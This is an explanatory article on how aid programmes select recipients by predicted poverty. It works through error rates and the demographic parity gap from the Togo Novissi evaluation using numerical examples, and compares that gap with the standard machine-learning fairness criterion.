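# Demographic parity as a measure of who is missed and who is over-included when algorithms allocate aid

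## How aid programmes select people by predicted poverty

In the study of social assistance, demographic parity measures how an aid programme divides its places among groups, such as women and men or speakers of different languages. It compares the share of a group that the programme selects with the share of that group that is truly poor, and the difference is the parity gap. The gap arises because many programmes lack direct data on who is poor and choose recipients by prediction. Researchers described the measure in 2022 when they evaluated Togo's Novissi cash transfers. An older machine learning criterion of the same name requires a programme to select every group at the same rate, regardless of how poor the group is.

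### Why programmes predict poverty

Most countries reserve some of their social programmes for selected people, according to *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022), a World Bank book. Where tax offices, land registries and employers record what people earn and own, officials can check an applicant's means directly. The book describes this verified means test as the only method with no built-in error, and as typical of high-income countries with formal economies and extensive data systems.

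Elsewhere, most of those records do not exist. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) contrasts a salaried worker, who leaves a steady record of wages, taxes and insurance contributions, with someone who sells food from home or works on a farm only at harvest, and who may leave almost no record. Earnings also fluctuate, so even a record of one month's earnings would be misleading. A government can still measure living standards by interviewing households about what they ate, bought and grew, but these interviews are too long and expensive to hold with every applicant. Governments therefore usually interview a sample of households and use the results to predict living standards for the rest.

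### From survey to list of recipients

The procedure has the same five steps whatever the data. Interviewers first survey a sample of households and record two things about each: its consumption, usually per person, and a set of traits that are cheap to observe. The consumption figure becomes the poverty benchmark, the measure that the programme treats as the truth about who is poor. Analysts then fit a model that predicts consumption from the cheap traits. In a common version this is a linear regression on the logarithm of consumption,

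log(consumption) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e,

where the x's are the traits, the b's are the weights that fit the sample best, and e is whatever the traits leave unexplained. In the third step the programme applies the fitted weights to everyone for whom it has the traits, which gives each household or person a score. It ranks them by score, and finally it decides where to cut the list.

A programme can use predicted consumption to select people in two ways. It can set a poverty line and select everybody predicted to fall below it, in which case it finds out how many people it has to pay only after applying the line. Or it can set a quota, the number or percentage of people it has money for, and fill it starting with those predicted to be poorest.

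Selecting everyone whose predicted consumption is below the poverty line tends to select too few people. A regression predicts the average consumption of households with given traits, so its predictions vary less than actual consumption, and it misses households that are much poorer than their traits suggest. If log consumption is normally distributed, 20% of households are poor, and the traits explain half of the variation, only about 12% of households will have predicted consumption below the line. A quota avoids this shortfall because it fixes the number selected in advance and uses the model only to rank households.

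### Three sources of data

The proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's consumption from easily observed traits. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) describe these as a usually small set of characteristics, such as the size of the household and the gender of its head. Housing, education and assets are also common. An enumerator records the answers on a short scorecard, which produces one score per household. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, names Colombia's Sisbén registry, Pakistan's Benazir Income Support Programme and Mexico's Progresa as schemes built on such tests. The method covers only households that have been surveyed. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a median cost of 13 dollars per survey, adjusted for local prices, and a median coverage of 21% of households in the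 registries that hold the answers.

Geographic targeting selects areas rather than individual households. Analysts estimate poverty in each district or village by combining surveys with census data or, more recently, with satellite images and phone records. The programme then ranks the areas and selects everyone in the poorest ones. Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme uses this method. Because every resident of an area gets the same decision, the method misses poor people in better-off areas and includes better-off people in poor areas. Even accurate maps leave this problem. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tests how well maps made from phone and satellite data identify the poorest areas under a limited budget. Its score is the overlap between two lists of areas, which does not count the poor households outside the chosen areas.

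Phone-based targeting uses mobile operators' records of when, where and how much their subscribers call and message, but not the content. GiveDirectly, a charity that first used this method to pay people in Togo during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes it in *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML* (2025). Researchers asked a sample of households 20 to 30 questions about demographics, spending and assets, matched the answers to those households' phone records, and trained a machine learning model to predict spending from phone use. The model gives each subscriber a score, including the great majority who were never interviewed. A system takes 6 to 18 months to set up, after which it can select recipients within days of their enrolling, or within seconds if the link to the operator is automatic.

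GiveDirectly also compared the methods in Togo, Malawi and Bangladesh by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen non-poor one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Proxy means tests scored between 0.78 and 0.85, phone records between 0.61 and 0.72, and location alone between 0.55 and 0.66. GiveDirectly has an interest in the phone method, so its finding that the method came second is easier to believe. Data sources can also be combined. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, includes a study from Afghanistan in which phone data and survey indicators together reached an AUC of 0.78.

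### How widely programmes use them

Many cash transfer programmes choose their recipients with proxy means tests, according to Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, who cite a count of 962 such programmes reaching 1.36 billion people in 2020. The scores are usually stored in a social registry, a database that several programmes share to assess eligibility. *Global Insights on Social Registries* (Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi, 2025) found registries in 62 of the 131 countries surveyed. They hold data on more than 1.1 billion people and cover, on average, about 41% of a country's population. Many are filled by mass surveys with long gaps in between, so a household's score may reflect its circumstances several years ago.

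Most registries predict poverty with proxy means tests, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Beyond the World Bank* (2024), a critique of the Bank's support for the method. Brazil's Cadastro Único instead relies largely on the income that families declare. It connected 94.5 million people to more than 60 federal programmes in September 2025 (World Bank, 2025). In Indonesia, households complained in 2026 that DTSEN, the national socio-economic database, had put them in the wrong class. Maharda (2026), in *Getting social assistance targeting right*, took the complaints as a reason to refine the system while keeping it.

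Phone-based targeting remains small by comparison. By September 2025 GiveDirectly had evaluated it in Togo, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Malawi and Bangladesh, and work in Kenya was under way. In Malawi it found 35% of recipients through phone data and the rest in person, which halved the cost of enrolling each additional person compared with fieldwork alone.

### Counting the errors

To judge any of these methods, an evaluator applies its selection rule to a sample of people whose consumption is known from a survey, then sorts them into four groups by whether they are poor and whether the rule selects them. For example, a district might have 1,000 people, 250 of them poor by the poverty benchmark, and a programme with a quota of 200.

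| | Poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 125 | 75 | 200 |
| Not selected | 125 | 675 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Five rates come out of the table, and they differ mainly in what the evaluator divides by.

- The exclusion error is the share of truly poor people whom the programme does not select: 125 of 250, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of truly poor people whom it does select, and so equals one minus the exclusion error. Here it is also 50%.
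- The inclusion error is the share of selected people who are not poor: 75 of 200, or 37.5%.
- Precision is the share of selected people who are truly poor, one minus the inclusion error: 62.5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-poor people whom the programme selects: 75 of 750, or 10%.

*Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) uses the same formulas for the two errors and mentions their older names, undercoverage for exclusion and leakage for inclusion. Some authors use "inclusion error" for what the list above calls the false positive rate. By that definition, the same 75 people give an inclusion error of 10% instead of 37.5%, so inclusion errors from two evaluations are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

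If the quota rises to 250, the number of poor people in the district, and half of the 50 extra recipients are poor, the programme selects 150 poor and 100 non-poor people and misses 100 poor people. The exclusion error and the inclusion error are then both 100 of 250, or 40%. The two rates are always equal when there are exactly as many places as poor people, because each place that goes to a non-poor person leaves one poor person without a place, and both rates have the same denominator.

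When a programme's quota differs from the number of poor people, its exclusion and inclusion errors also differ, and part of the error comes from the quota rather than the model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a programme on Ethiopia's 2015 living standards survey, which covers 4,694 households, about a third of them below the international poverty line of $3 a day. They assumed the programme could cover 5% of households, which they took as typical for cash transfers. At that size, even a perfect ranking would reach at most 5 of every 33 poor households, an exclusion error of about 85%. In general, a programme with Q places and P poor people, where Q is smaller than P, cannot bring its exclusion error below 1 − Q/P. A high exclusion error may therefore reflect a small budget as much as a bad formula.

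The best-known error rates for proxy means tests come from *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018), which tried several versions on survey data from nine African countries. Standard tests helped to filter out the non-poor but excluded many of the poor. Yamin reports that, on average, a basic test missed about 72% of poor people (the exclusion error), and about 37% of the people it selected were not poor (the inclusion error). The 28% of poor people who were selected made up 63% of all those selected, so the tests must have selected, very roughly, 44 people for every 100 who were poor. Methods that fit the model to the poorer end of the distribution, such as quantile regression, generally did better.

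Newer results look better, though they are only loosely comparable. Pritadrajati reports that in Bangladesh a proxy means test built with machine learning missed 48% of the poorest households and a phone-based model missed 68%. For Indonesia, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray cut the exclusion error, the share of poor households missed, from 28% to 20% by fitting separate models to clusters of neighbouring districts. However, they counted the bottom 40% of households as poor, and a larger target group is easier to reach. A lottery would miss 60% of the poor if the poor and the places each made up 40% of households, and 80% if each made up 20%.

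Programmes can also reach more poor people without better predictions, by changing how they split the budget. Yamin tested this in simulations on household surveys from nine African countries, keeping the predictions of an ordinary proxy means test and changing only the split. Programmes usually treat each prediction as exact and concentrate money on the households with the largest predicted shortfalls, some of which are prediction errors. His rule reduces those payments according to how uncertain each estimate is, and it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people under the same budget ceiling.

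All of these figures are totals for a whole population, and the simplest, the share of people whom a programme classifies correctly, is the least helpful. In the imaginary district it is 80% with either quota, but a programme that paid nobody would score 75%. Pritadrajati adds that average accuracy can rise while a programme keeps missing the same households. With 250 places, the district's programme misses 100 poor people. Every rate in the list above would be the same whether those people came proportionally from every part of the population or 90 of them were widows living alone. To find out which groups the errors affect, an evaluator has to count the errors in each group separately.

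## How the parity gap is calculated

The formula for the parity gap comes from the evaluation of Novissi, the emergency cash transfers that Togo began paying through mobile phones in 2020. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, checked whether phone-based targeting and its alternatives favoured some groups over others. For each group they computed

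DP = (TP + FP)/N − (TP + FN)/N

where DP stands for demographic parity and N is the number of people in the group. TP, the true positives, are the group's poor people whom the programme selects. FP, the false positives, are non-poor people whom it selects, and FN, the false negatives, are poor people whom it misses. So (TP + FP)/N is the share of the group that gets a place, and (TP + FN)/N is the group's poverty rate.

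An imaginary district has 1,000 people, 300 of them poor, and is made up of two groups. Its programme has 300 places.

| | Group A | Group B | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (N) | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Poor people | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Selected people | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Selected and poor (TP) | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Selected but not poor (FP) | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Poor but not selected (FN) | 70 | 70 | 140 |
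| Share selected | 50% | 16.7% | 30% |
| Poverty rate | 45% | 20% | 30% |
| Parity gap, in points | +5 | −3.3 | 0 |

The programme selects 50% of Group A, where 45% are poor, so it over-targets the group by 5 percentage points (a gap of +5). It selects 16.7% of Group B, where 20% are poor, so it under-targets that group by 3.3 points (a gap of −3.3).

The true positives appear in both fractions and cancel, so the formula shortens to (FP − FN)/N. For Group A that is (90 − 70)/400, or +5 percentage points. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many people in each group were selected and how many are poor, but not how many of those selected are poor. If only 80 of Group A's 200 recipients were poor instead of 110, its gap would still be +5 points.

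In Togo the evaluators took both counts from a simulation on 4,171 households in a 2018–2019 national survey. They treated the 29% of households with the lowest consumption as poor, and the 29% that a given method ranked poorest as selected, because Novissi had money for 29% of the people who registered in the eligible areas. They computed gaps by gender, ethnicity, religion, age group, disability, number of children and marital status, and for a combined "vulnerable" group of anyone who was female, over 60, disabled or single, or who had more than five children. The survey recorded these traits for the head of the household, and the simulation paid only heads. The gap for women is therefore a gap for female household heads, and each household counts equally whatever its size.

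### Standard demographic parity

In machine learning, "demographic parity" normally has a different meaning. An algorithm satisfies it if the probability of each decision is the same in every group (Patty and Penn 2022, *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*). For an aid programme, this means equal selection rates. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for checking models for bias, measures departures from parity by subtracting the smallest group selection rate from the largest. Its function for this takes the true outcomes as an input, but the measure's definition involves only the decisions. In the example, the result is 50 − 16.7 = 33.3 points, whether Group A is the poorer or the richer group.

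To satisfy the standard criterion, the programme would have to select 30% of each group, or 120 people from Group A and 180 from Group B. The parity gaps would then be 30 − 45 = −15 points for Group A and 30 − 20 = +10 points for Group B. The programme would pass the standard test but under-target Group A, which has the higher poverty rate, by 15 points, three times the amount by which the original programme over-targeted it. A programme with no parity gap would select 180 people from Group A and 120 from Group B, and Fairlearn would report a difference of 25 points, which is the difference between the two poverty rates.

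The difference between two groups' parity gaps equals the difference between their selection rates minus the difference between their poverty rates, here 33.3 − 25 = 8.3 points. If the groups had the same poverty rate, ranking them by parity gap or by selection rate would give the same order.

Patty and Penn doubt that the standard criterion is a reasonable goal when the true rates differ between groups, as poverty rates usually do. They add that an algorithm can satisfy it without responding to any data. For example, a lottery for the 300 places would on average select 30% of each group but reach only about 90 of the 300 poor people, while the original programme reached 160. They also describe the standard criterion as transparent and easy to compute. In aid programmes, it can also be computed without knowing who is poor, whereas the accuracy of the parity gap depends on the poverty benchmark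 used.

The use of "demographic parity" for different measures has caused some confusion. Aiken and colleagues first gave the usual meaning, benefits in proportion to each group's size, and then said that they would evaluate "demographic parity among the poor". Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) used the Togo definition in their work on survey sampling, *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, and noted in a footnote that it differs from other definitions in the literature. For Nigeria, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, called a closely related measure "statistical parity", which Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* lists as another name for the standard criterion. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained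 of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

Both meanings require a programme to divide its places among groups in proportion to their share of some population. The standard criterion uses the whole population, so Group A, with 40% of the people, should get 40% of the places. The parity gap uses only the poor, so Group A, with 60% of the poor, should get 60% of the places.

### The gap as a share of beneficiaries

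An evaluator can also calculate the gap from the list of recipients, by subtracting a group's share of all poor people from its share of all beneficiaries. Group A has 200 of the 300 beneficiaries (66.7%) and 180 of the 300 poor people (60%), so its gap is +6.7 points. Group B has 33.3% of the beneficiaries and 40% of the poor people, so its gap is −6.7 points.

This share-of-beneficiaries form follows from the parity gap whenever there are as many places as poor people. Write S for the number of people selected from the group, P for the number of poor people in it, N for its size and Q for the total number of places. The parity gap is (S − P)/N, so S − P equals the gap times N. The group's share of beneficiaries is S/Q, and its share of the poor is P/Q, because the number of poor people is also Q. Then

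S/Q − P/Q = (S − P)/Q = gap × N/Q

For Group A this gives 5 × 400/300 = 6.7 points, and for Group B −3.3 × 600/300 = −6.7 points.

In Nigeria, Smythe and Blumenstock also divided the difference by the group's share of the poor, which expresses it as a percentage of that share. Group A's 6.7 points on a base of 60% become +11.1%, and Group B's −6.7 on a base of 40% become −16.7%. A simpler version compares counts, without any division. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) simulated aid programmes in ten countries and counted how many rural and urban areas each programme would select with satellite predictions and how many with survey data. Applied to people, this method would show Group A with 20 more places than it should have and Group B with 20 fewer.

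In the example all four versions describe the same 20 places, and they differ in the denominator.

| Measure | Divided by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus or shortage of places | nothing | +20 | −20 |
| Parity gap | people in the group | +5 points | −3.3 points |
| Share-of-beneficiaries form | all places | +6.7 points | −6.7 points |
| Relative form used for Nigeria | the group's poor people | +11.1% | −16.7% |

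The choice of form affects how serious a disparity looks. With only two groups, the share-of-beneficiaries form always gives equal and opposite numbers, so it cannot show which group the error affects more. The parity gap makes Group B's loss look smaller than Group A's gain because it spreads the 20 lost places over 600 people. The relative form compares those 20 places with Group B's 120 poor people, which makes Group B's loss larger than Group A's gain. But the relative form swings widely for small groups. For example, a group with 3 poor people and 6 places would show +100%.

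The parity gap is also less reliable for small groups, because evaluators compute it from samples. In a survey of 4,171 households, a group that makes up 2% of the sample has about 83 households, so one household more or fewer on the list changes the group's gap by 1.2 percentage points. For Nigeria, Smythe and Blumenstock resampled their data 1,000 times (bootstrapping) to put a confidence interval around each figure.

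### When the budget does not match the number of poor people

The derivation above assumed as many places as poor people. Under that condition the gaps also have to balance. If each gap is multiplied by the size of its group, the results add up to zero: 5% of 400 people is 20, and −3.3% of 600 people is −20. One group can be over-targeted only if another is under-targeted. In general, the average gap, weighted by group size, is

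average gap = (places − poor people)/population

and this depends on the size of the programme alone. No improvement in the predictions can change it.

Suppose the district can pay only 150 people and selects only poor people, 90 from Group A and 60 from Group B, in proportion to the number of poor people in each group. The average gap is (150 − 300)/1,000 = −15 points. Group A has a selection rate of 22.5% against a poverty rate of 45%, a gap of −22.5 points, and Group B has 10% against 20%, a gap of −10 points. The programme reaches half of the poor people in each group, but the gaps make both groups appear under-targeted, and Group A more than twice as neglected as Group B.

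Subtracting the average gap still leaves −7.5 for Group A and +5 for Group B, which looks like discrimination against the poorer group. When a programme reaches the same fraction q of the poor in every group, each group's gap is −(1 − q) times its poverty rate, so the poorest groups show the largest shortfall.

The share-of-beneficiaries form gives the right answer here. Group A has 90 of 150 places, or 60%, and 60% of the poor, so its difference is zero, and so is Group B's. The algebra shows why. With Q places and P_all poor people in the district,

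S/Q − P/P_all = (N/Q) × (selection rate − (Q/P_all) × poverty rate)

The term in the last brackets is a parity gap with the poverty rate scaled down to the budget. Group A's poverty rate of 45% becomes 22.5%, which matches its selection rate. When a programme has fewer places than there are poor people, an evaluator who keeps the original poverty line should therefore use the share-of-beneficiaries form.

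Aid programmes often cover fewer people than are in need. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites United Nations figures for 2026 that count 239 million people in need of humanitarian aid, while the most urgent part of the appeal covers 87 million of them, or 36%. Smythe and Blumenstock put Nigeria's poverty rate at 40.5% and reported fairness for a programme there that covered 10% of the population. Their text defined an allocation as fair if the fraction of a group receiving transfers equals the fraction that is truly poor. With those numbers, this definition would give every targeting method, including a perfect one, an average gap of −30.5 points. But the equation they used compares each group's share of beneficiaries with its share of the poor, so their results do not have this problem.

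The Togo evaluation dealt with the budget differently, by moving the poverty line. About 57% of the surveyed households lived on less than $1.90 a day, the international poverty line at the time. Comparing that rate with a quota of 29% would have given an average gap of −28 percentage points. The evaluators instead counted only the poorest 29% as poor, so the gaps averaged zero. This narrowed the meaning of "truly poor". The cut-off fell at $1.17 a day, so the audit classed a household living on $1.50 as non-poor and counted a place given to it as an error.

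The two solutions can give different results even for a programme without errors. If the 150 poorest people in the district are 100 members of Group A and 50 of Group B, a perfect ranking selects exactly those 150. Both parity gaps are zero when measured against the poorest 150. When all 300 poor people are the benchmark, Group A has a surplus of 6.7 points, because it has 66.7% of the places and 60% of the poor. A government that wants to reach the very poorest should prefer the first calculation, and one that regards everyone under the line as equally entitled should prefer the second.

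A programme can also have more places than there are people it wants to reach. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, note that an agency looking for the worst-off 5% may decide to screen 10% because its predictions are imperfect. The average gap would then be +5 points, and most groups would look over-targeted by design. In later work, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat capacity as a choice the planner makes, alongside the data and the size of the benefit. A district that raised its quota from 300 to 400 would raise its average gap by 10 points without changing its formula. When two programmes differ in size, the difference between their gaps therefore largely reflects their budgets. For this reason, Smythe and Blumenstock also plotted some groups' share of transfers over a range of programme sizes, with a horizontal line marking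 the group's share of the poor.

The Togo evaluation included one measure that does not depend on the budget, the normalised rank residual. This is a person's position in the predicted ranking minus their position in the true one, divided by the number of people in the ranking. Counting from the poorest, someone who is truly 100th out of 1,000 but whom the model places 300th has a residual of +0.2. If a group's residuals are mostly positive, the model ranks most of its members as richer than they are. The parity gap changes only when such an error moves someone across the cut-off, so in a programme with 300 places it would not change if a model wrongly moved a person from 400th place to 900th.

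### Using a poverty line instead of a quota

Soman and colleagues had no quota. They counted a household as selected if the model predicted consumption below $1.90 a day, and subtracted from each group's predicted poverty rate the share that truly lived below that line. Their formula is otherwise the same, with the group size written explicitly. (They describe its terms as rates, but since the formula divides them by the number of people in the group, they have to be counts.)

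Without a quota, the gaps need not balance, and their average, weighted by group size, equals the predicted poverty rate of the whole population minus the true one. Suppose that in the example the model places 170 members of Group A and 70 members of Group B below the line. Group A's gap is 42.5 − 45 = −2.5 points and Group B's is 11.7 − 20 = −8.3 points. The average is −6 points, because the model classifies 240 people as poor when 300 are. Both groups lose, Group B more than Group A, whereas under a quota Group A would have gained at Group B's expense.

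Whether the average gap is positive or negative depends on how common poverty is. The model described earlier classifies 12% of people as poor when 20% are, so its average gap is −8 points. Where most people are poor, the gap becomes positive, because the poverty line lies above the middle of the distribution and the predictions cluster below the line. With a true poverty rate of 57%, as in the Togo survey, the same model would classify about 60% of people as poor, and the average gap would be +3 points.

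The share-of-beneficiaries form is less helpful with a poverty line than with a small budget. In the example, it gives +10.8 points for Group A, which has 70.8% of the recipients and 60% of the poor, and −10.8 for Group B. These figures correctly describe how the model divides the places between the groups, but they do not reflect the 60 missing places. If a model found exactly half of the poor people in each group and nobody else, the form would give zero for both groups. With a quota of 150, that would be a fair assessment of the model, because the money would have run out. With a poverty line, the model itself causes the shortfall, so an evaluator also needs the ordinary parity gaps.

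### Adding the gaps together

An audit of ten ethnic groups produces ten gaps, and it is tempting to reduce them to one figure. A plain sum is useless, since positive and negative gaps cancel. Soman and colleagues therefore added up the absolute values and called the result absolute demographic deviance:

ADD = |gap 1| + |gap 2| + … + |gap G|

where G is the number of groups. They meant it to capture inclusion and exclusion errors in a single number, and they used it to compare ways of choosing whom to survey, with the regions of Togo as the groups. In the example, with 300 places, it is 5 + 3.3 = 8.3 points.

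The sum gives every group the same weight, regardless of size. A gap of −20 points adds 20 to the total whether it concerns 10 people, of whom 2 have lost a place, or 1,000 people, of whom 200 have. The total also grows with the number of groups. If the evaluator divides Group B into two halves that each have a gap of −3.3 points, the total rises from 8.3 to 11.7, although the programme has not changed. Dividing a group can never reduce the total, because the group's gap is a weighted average of its parts' gaps, so at least one part must have a gap at least as far from zero. An absolute demographic deviance for two genders is therefore not comparable with one for ten ethnic groups.

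Dividing a group more finely sometimes reveals a disparity. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early paper on algorithmic fairness, points out that statistical parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. Similarly, a small parity gap for a group can hide larger gaps within it. Suppose that 200 members of Group B live in households headed by women. Sixty of them are poor and the programme selects 20, so their gap is 10 − 30 = −20 points. Among the other 400, 60 are poor and the programme selects 80, a gap of +5 points. The gap for Group B as a whole is still −3.3. Absolute demographic deviance rises from 8.3 to 30 when the two subsets are counted separately, but an evaluator who saw only those two totals could not tell how much of the increase came from a real disparity and how much from having three groups instead of two.

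Weighting each absolute gap by the group's share of the population removes the part of the increase that comes only from having more groups. With two groups, the weighted average is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3.3 = 4 points, and it stays at 4 if Group B is split into identical halves. It rises to 8 when households headed by women are counted separately. When there are as many places as poor people, half the weighted average is the number of places that would have to move between groups to close every gap, as a percentage of the population. That is 2% (20 places) with two groups and 4% (40 places) with households headed by women counted separately.

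Neither total works for a programme with too few places. In the district that paid 150 poor people without a mistake, absolute demographic deviance is 22.5 + 10 = 32.5 points, almost four times that of the programme that made 140 exclusion errors with 300 places. To compare programmes of different sizes, an evaluator would instead have to add up the differences in the share-of-beneficiaries form, which gives zero for the first programme and 13.3 for the second.

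## What positive, negative and zero gaps reveal about errors

The short form of the parity gap, (FP − FN)/N, subtracts the number of poor people missed in a group from the number of non-poor people selected, so the two kinds of mistake offset each other. In the imaginary district with 300 places and 300 poor people, the programme made 160 mistakes in Group A, where it selected 90 non-poor people and missed 70 poor ones. It made 120 in Group B, where it selected 50 non-poor people and also missed 70 poor ones. The gaps of +5 and −3.3 points reflect only the net differences, which are 20 more people selected than were poor in Group A and 20 fewer in Group B.

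### The smallest error that fits a gap

Rearranging the formula gives the number of poor people missed:

FN = FP − gap × N

In Group B, gap × N is −3.3% of 600, or −20 people, so FN = FP + 20. Since FP cannot be negative, the programme must have missed at least 20 poor people in the group. It missed 70, because it also gave 50 of the group's places to non-poor members. In Group A, the same calculation gives FP = FN + 20, so the programme must have selected at least 20 non-poor people there, and it selected 90.

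These minimums can also be expressed as rates. An under-targeted group's exclusion error is at least the size of the gap divided by the poverty rate. For Group B, that minimum is 3.3/20, or 16.7%, while the true exclusion error is 58.3%. An over-targeted group's inclusion error is at least the gap divided by the selection rate. For Group A, that minimum is 5/50, or 10%, while the true inclusion error is 45%.

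A group can have a positive gap even if the programme misses none of its poor people, and a negative gap even if the programme selects none of its non-poor people. The table compares the original programme with the best and worst programmes that select 200 people from Group A and 100 from Group B. All three have the same gaps, +5 and −3.3 points.

| | Best case | Original | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
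| Group A: poor people missed, of 180 | 0 | 70 | 180 |
| Group A: non-poor people selected | 20 | 90 | 200 |
| Group B: poor people missed, of 120 | 20 | 70 | 120 |
| Group B: non-poor people selected | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| District: poor people reached, of 300 | 280 | 160 | 0 |

Group A is over-targeted, but 70 of its 180 poor members still miss out on aid, the same number as in Group B. "Over-targeted" describes how many places a group gets, and those places may go to members who are not poor.

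A programme can miss every poor person in a group only if there are enough non-poor people to fill the places. Groups with very high poverty rates do not have enough. If 70% of a group is poor and the programme selects 70% of it, at least 40% of the group must be both poor and selected, so recall cannot fall below 57%. The gap therefore limits the possible errors more tightly where poverty is widespread.

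The minimum can be far below the true figure in real programmes too. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives figures from a 2004 survey on Bolsa Escola, a Brazilian cash transfer for low-income families with school-age children. Of 18.8 million households with children aged 7 to 14, 5.4 million had incomes low enough to qualify and 4.5 million received the transfer. The gap for these households as a whole was −4.7 points, which means the programme missed at least 0.9 million qualifying households. The true number was 2.8 million, because 1.9 million of the recipients had incomes above the limit.

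### What a zero gap means

A zero gap means that the programme selected as many non-poor people from the group as it missed poor ones, whether that number is zero or large. The same World Bank book illustrates this, without using the parity gap, with an economy of ten people. A programme has two places, meant for the two poorest, who live on $6 and $8. One version selects those two, another selects the people with $8 and $11, and a third selects those with $11 and $15. The exclusion errors are 0%, 50% and 100%, but the parity gap is zero each time because there are as many places as intended recipients.

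What a zero gap does guarantee is that precision equals recall. With S people selected from the group and P poor people in it, precision is TP/S and recall is TP/P, and a zero gap means S = P. More generally, as long as the programme reaches at least one poor person,

precision/recall = P/S = poverty rate/selection rate

An over-targeted group therefore has higher recall than precision (61% and 55% in Group A), and the reverse is true of an under-targeted group (42% and 50% in Group B). If the programme reaches no poor people, precision and recall are both zero whatever the gap.

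When the gap is zero, the share of needy people missed equals the share of recipients who are not needy, but both can be high or low. In the Togo evaluation, the gap for the whole sample was zero by design. When Aiken and colleagues simulated a nationwide programme, precision and recall were both 24% for the occupation rule Novissi first used, 50% for phone-based targeting and 63% for a proxy means test, compared with 29% for a lottery. Nowak ranked households in several humanitarian surveys and selected the same number that a food security measure classed as needy. The share of needy households missed ranged from 18% in Kismayo, Somalia, to 80% in a Libyan survey that contained only ten needy households.

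A gap can also be close to zero without a quota. *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann, 2023) compares two proxy means tests for Tanzania on the same 300 households, of which 118 were poor. One test was fitted to consumption recorded in diaries and the other to consumption recalled from memory. The diary-based test selected 117 households, 42 of them non-poor, and missed 43 poor ones, so its gap for the whole sample was −0.3 points. The memory-based test missed fewer poor households (25), but it selected 159 households, 66 of them non-poor, so its gap was +13.7 points.

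### Whose places the extra ones are

When the number of places is fixed, extra places for one group leave fewer for poor people in other groups. Group B has 100 places and 120 poor members, so 20 must go without, however well the programme ranks them. Those 20 places went to Group A, which has 200 places for 180 poor people. Another 50 poor people in Group B were missed because places went to non-poor members of their own group.

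By the same arithmetic, 20 of the district's 140 missed poor people miss out because of how the programme divides places between the groups, and the other 120 because of how it ranks people within them (70 in Group A and 50 in Group B). Closing both gaps would move only 20 places, so it could reach at most 20 more poor people.

Whether a surplus hurts anybody depends on the budget. *Measurement and Interpretation*, a section of the World Bank book, describes two thought experiments. In one, the programme has too little money for all the poor. A poor person excluded by mistake is in the same position as one excluded because the programme is small, and every non-poor recipient uses money that could have gone to a poor person. Reducing inclusion errors then helps reduce exclusion errors. The book applies this to countries that are just starting to build social assistance. Programmes covered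 8% of the population in Ethiopia, where 34% were poor, 6% in Kenya, where 34% were poor, and 13% in Tanzania, where 47% were poor. Madagascar had more than 20 poor people for each person its programmes served.

In the other thought experiment, the budget is large enough to cover every poor person as well as the non-poor recipients, who add to the cost but take nobody's place. Some poor people still miss out because of faults in the selection method or in delivery, and removing the non-poor recipients would not bring them in.

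Suppose the district's government responds to the audit by paying for 20 more places in Group B and leaves Group A alone. The programme grows to 320 places, Group B's gap closes, and Group A's stays at +5 points. Group A's surplus now costs the government 20 payments but takes no places from Group B. An under-targeted group has the same complaint whether the budget is fixed or growing, but its extra places have to come from another group only if the budget is fixed.

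In the parity gap, each exclusion error cancels one inclusion error, whatever the budget. *Measurement and Interpretation* describes a growing consensus that exclusion errors should weigh more, which it traces to human rights arguments and to the goal of universal social protection. On that view, a group with 50 errors of each kind is treated worse than a group with none, although both have a gap of zero.

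### Recall and rank beside the gap

The simplest supplement is each group's recall. In the example it is 61% for Group A and 42% for Group B, so here recall and the parity gap both favour Group A. They need not agree. If the programme had reached 60 of Group A's poor members and 80 of Group B's, with the same 200 and 100 places, the gaps would still be +5 and −3.3 points. But a poor person would have had a 33% chance of selection in Group A, the over-targeted group, and a 67% chance in Group B. (Equal error rates across groups are a fairness criterion in their own right, and one that can conflict with parity.)

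Unlike the parity gap, recall requires an evaluator to know which of the poor people were selected. It is also noisier, since it uses only a group's poor members. At the average poverty rate, a group of 83 households from the Togo survey would include about 24 poor ones. Adding or removing one poor household from the list would change the group's recall by about 4 points, but its parity gap by only 1.2 points.

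Both measures depend on where the programme makes its cut, but the normalised rank residual does not. It is the difference between a person's predicted and true positions, as a share of the ranking. Aiken and colleagues drew a box plot of the residuals for each group, with a line at the median and a box around the middle half. A box to the right of zero means the method tends to rank that group as too rich, and a box to the left means it tends to rank the group as too poor. The whole population's residuals add up to zero because both rankings contain the same positions, so if one group's average is above zero, another's must be below it.

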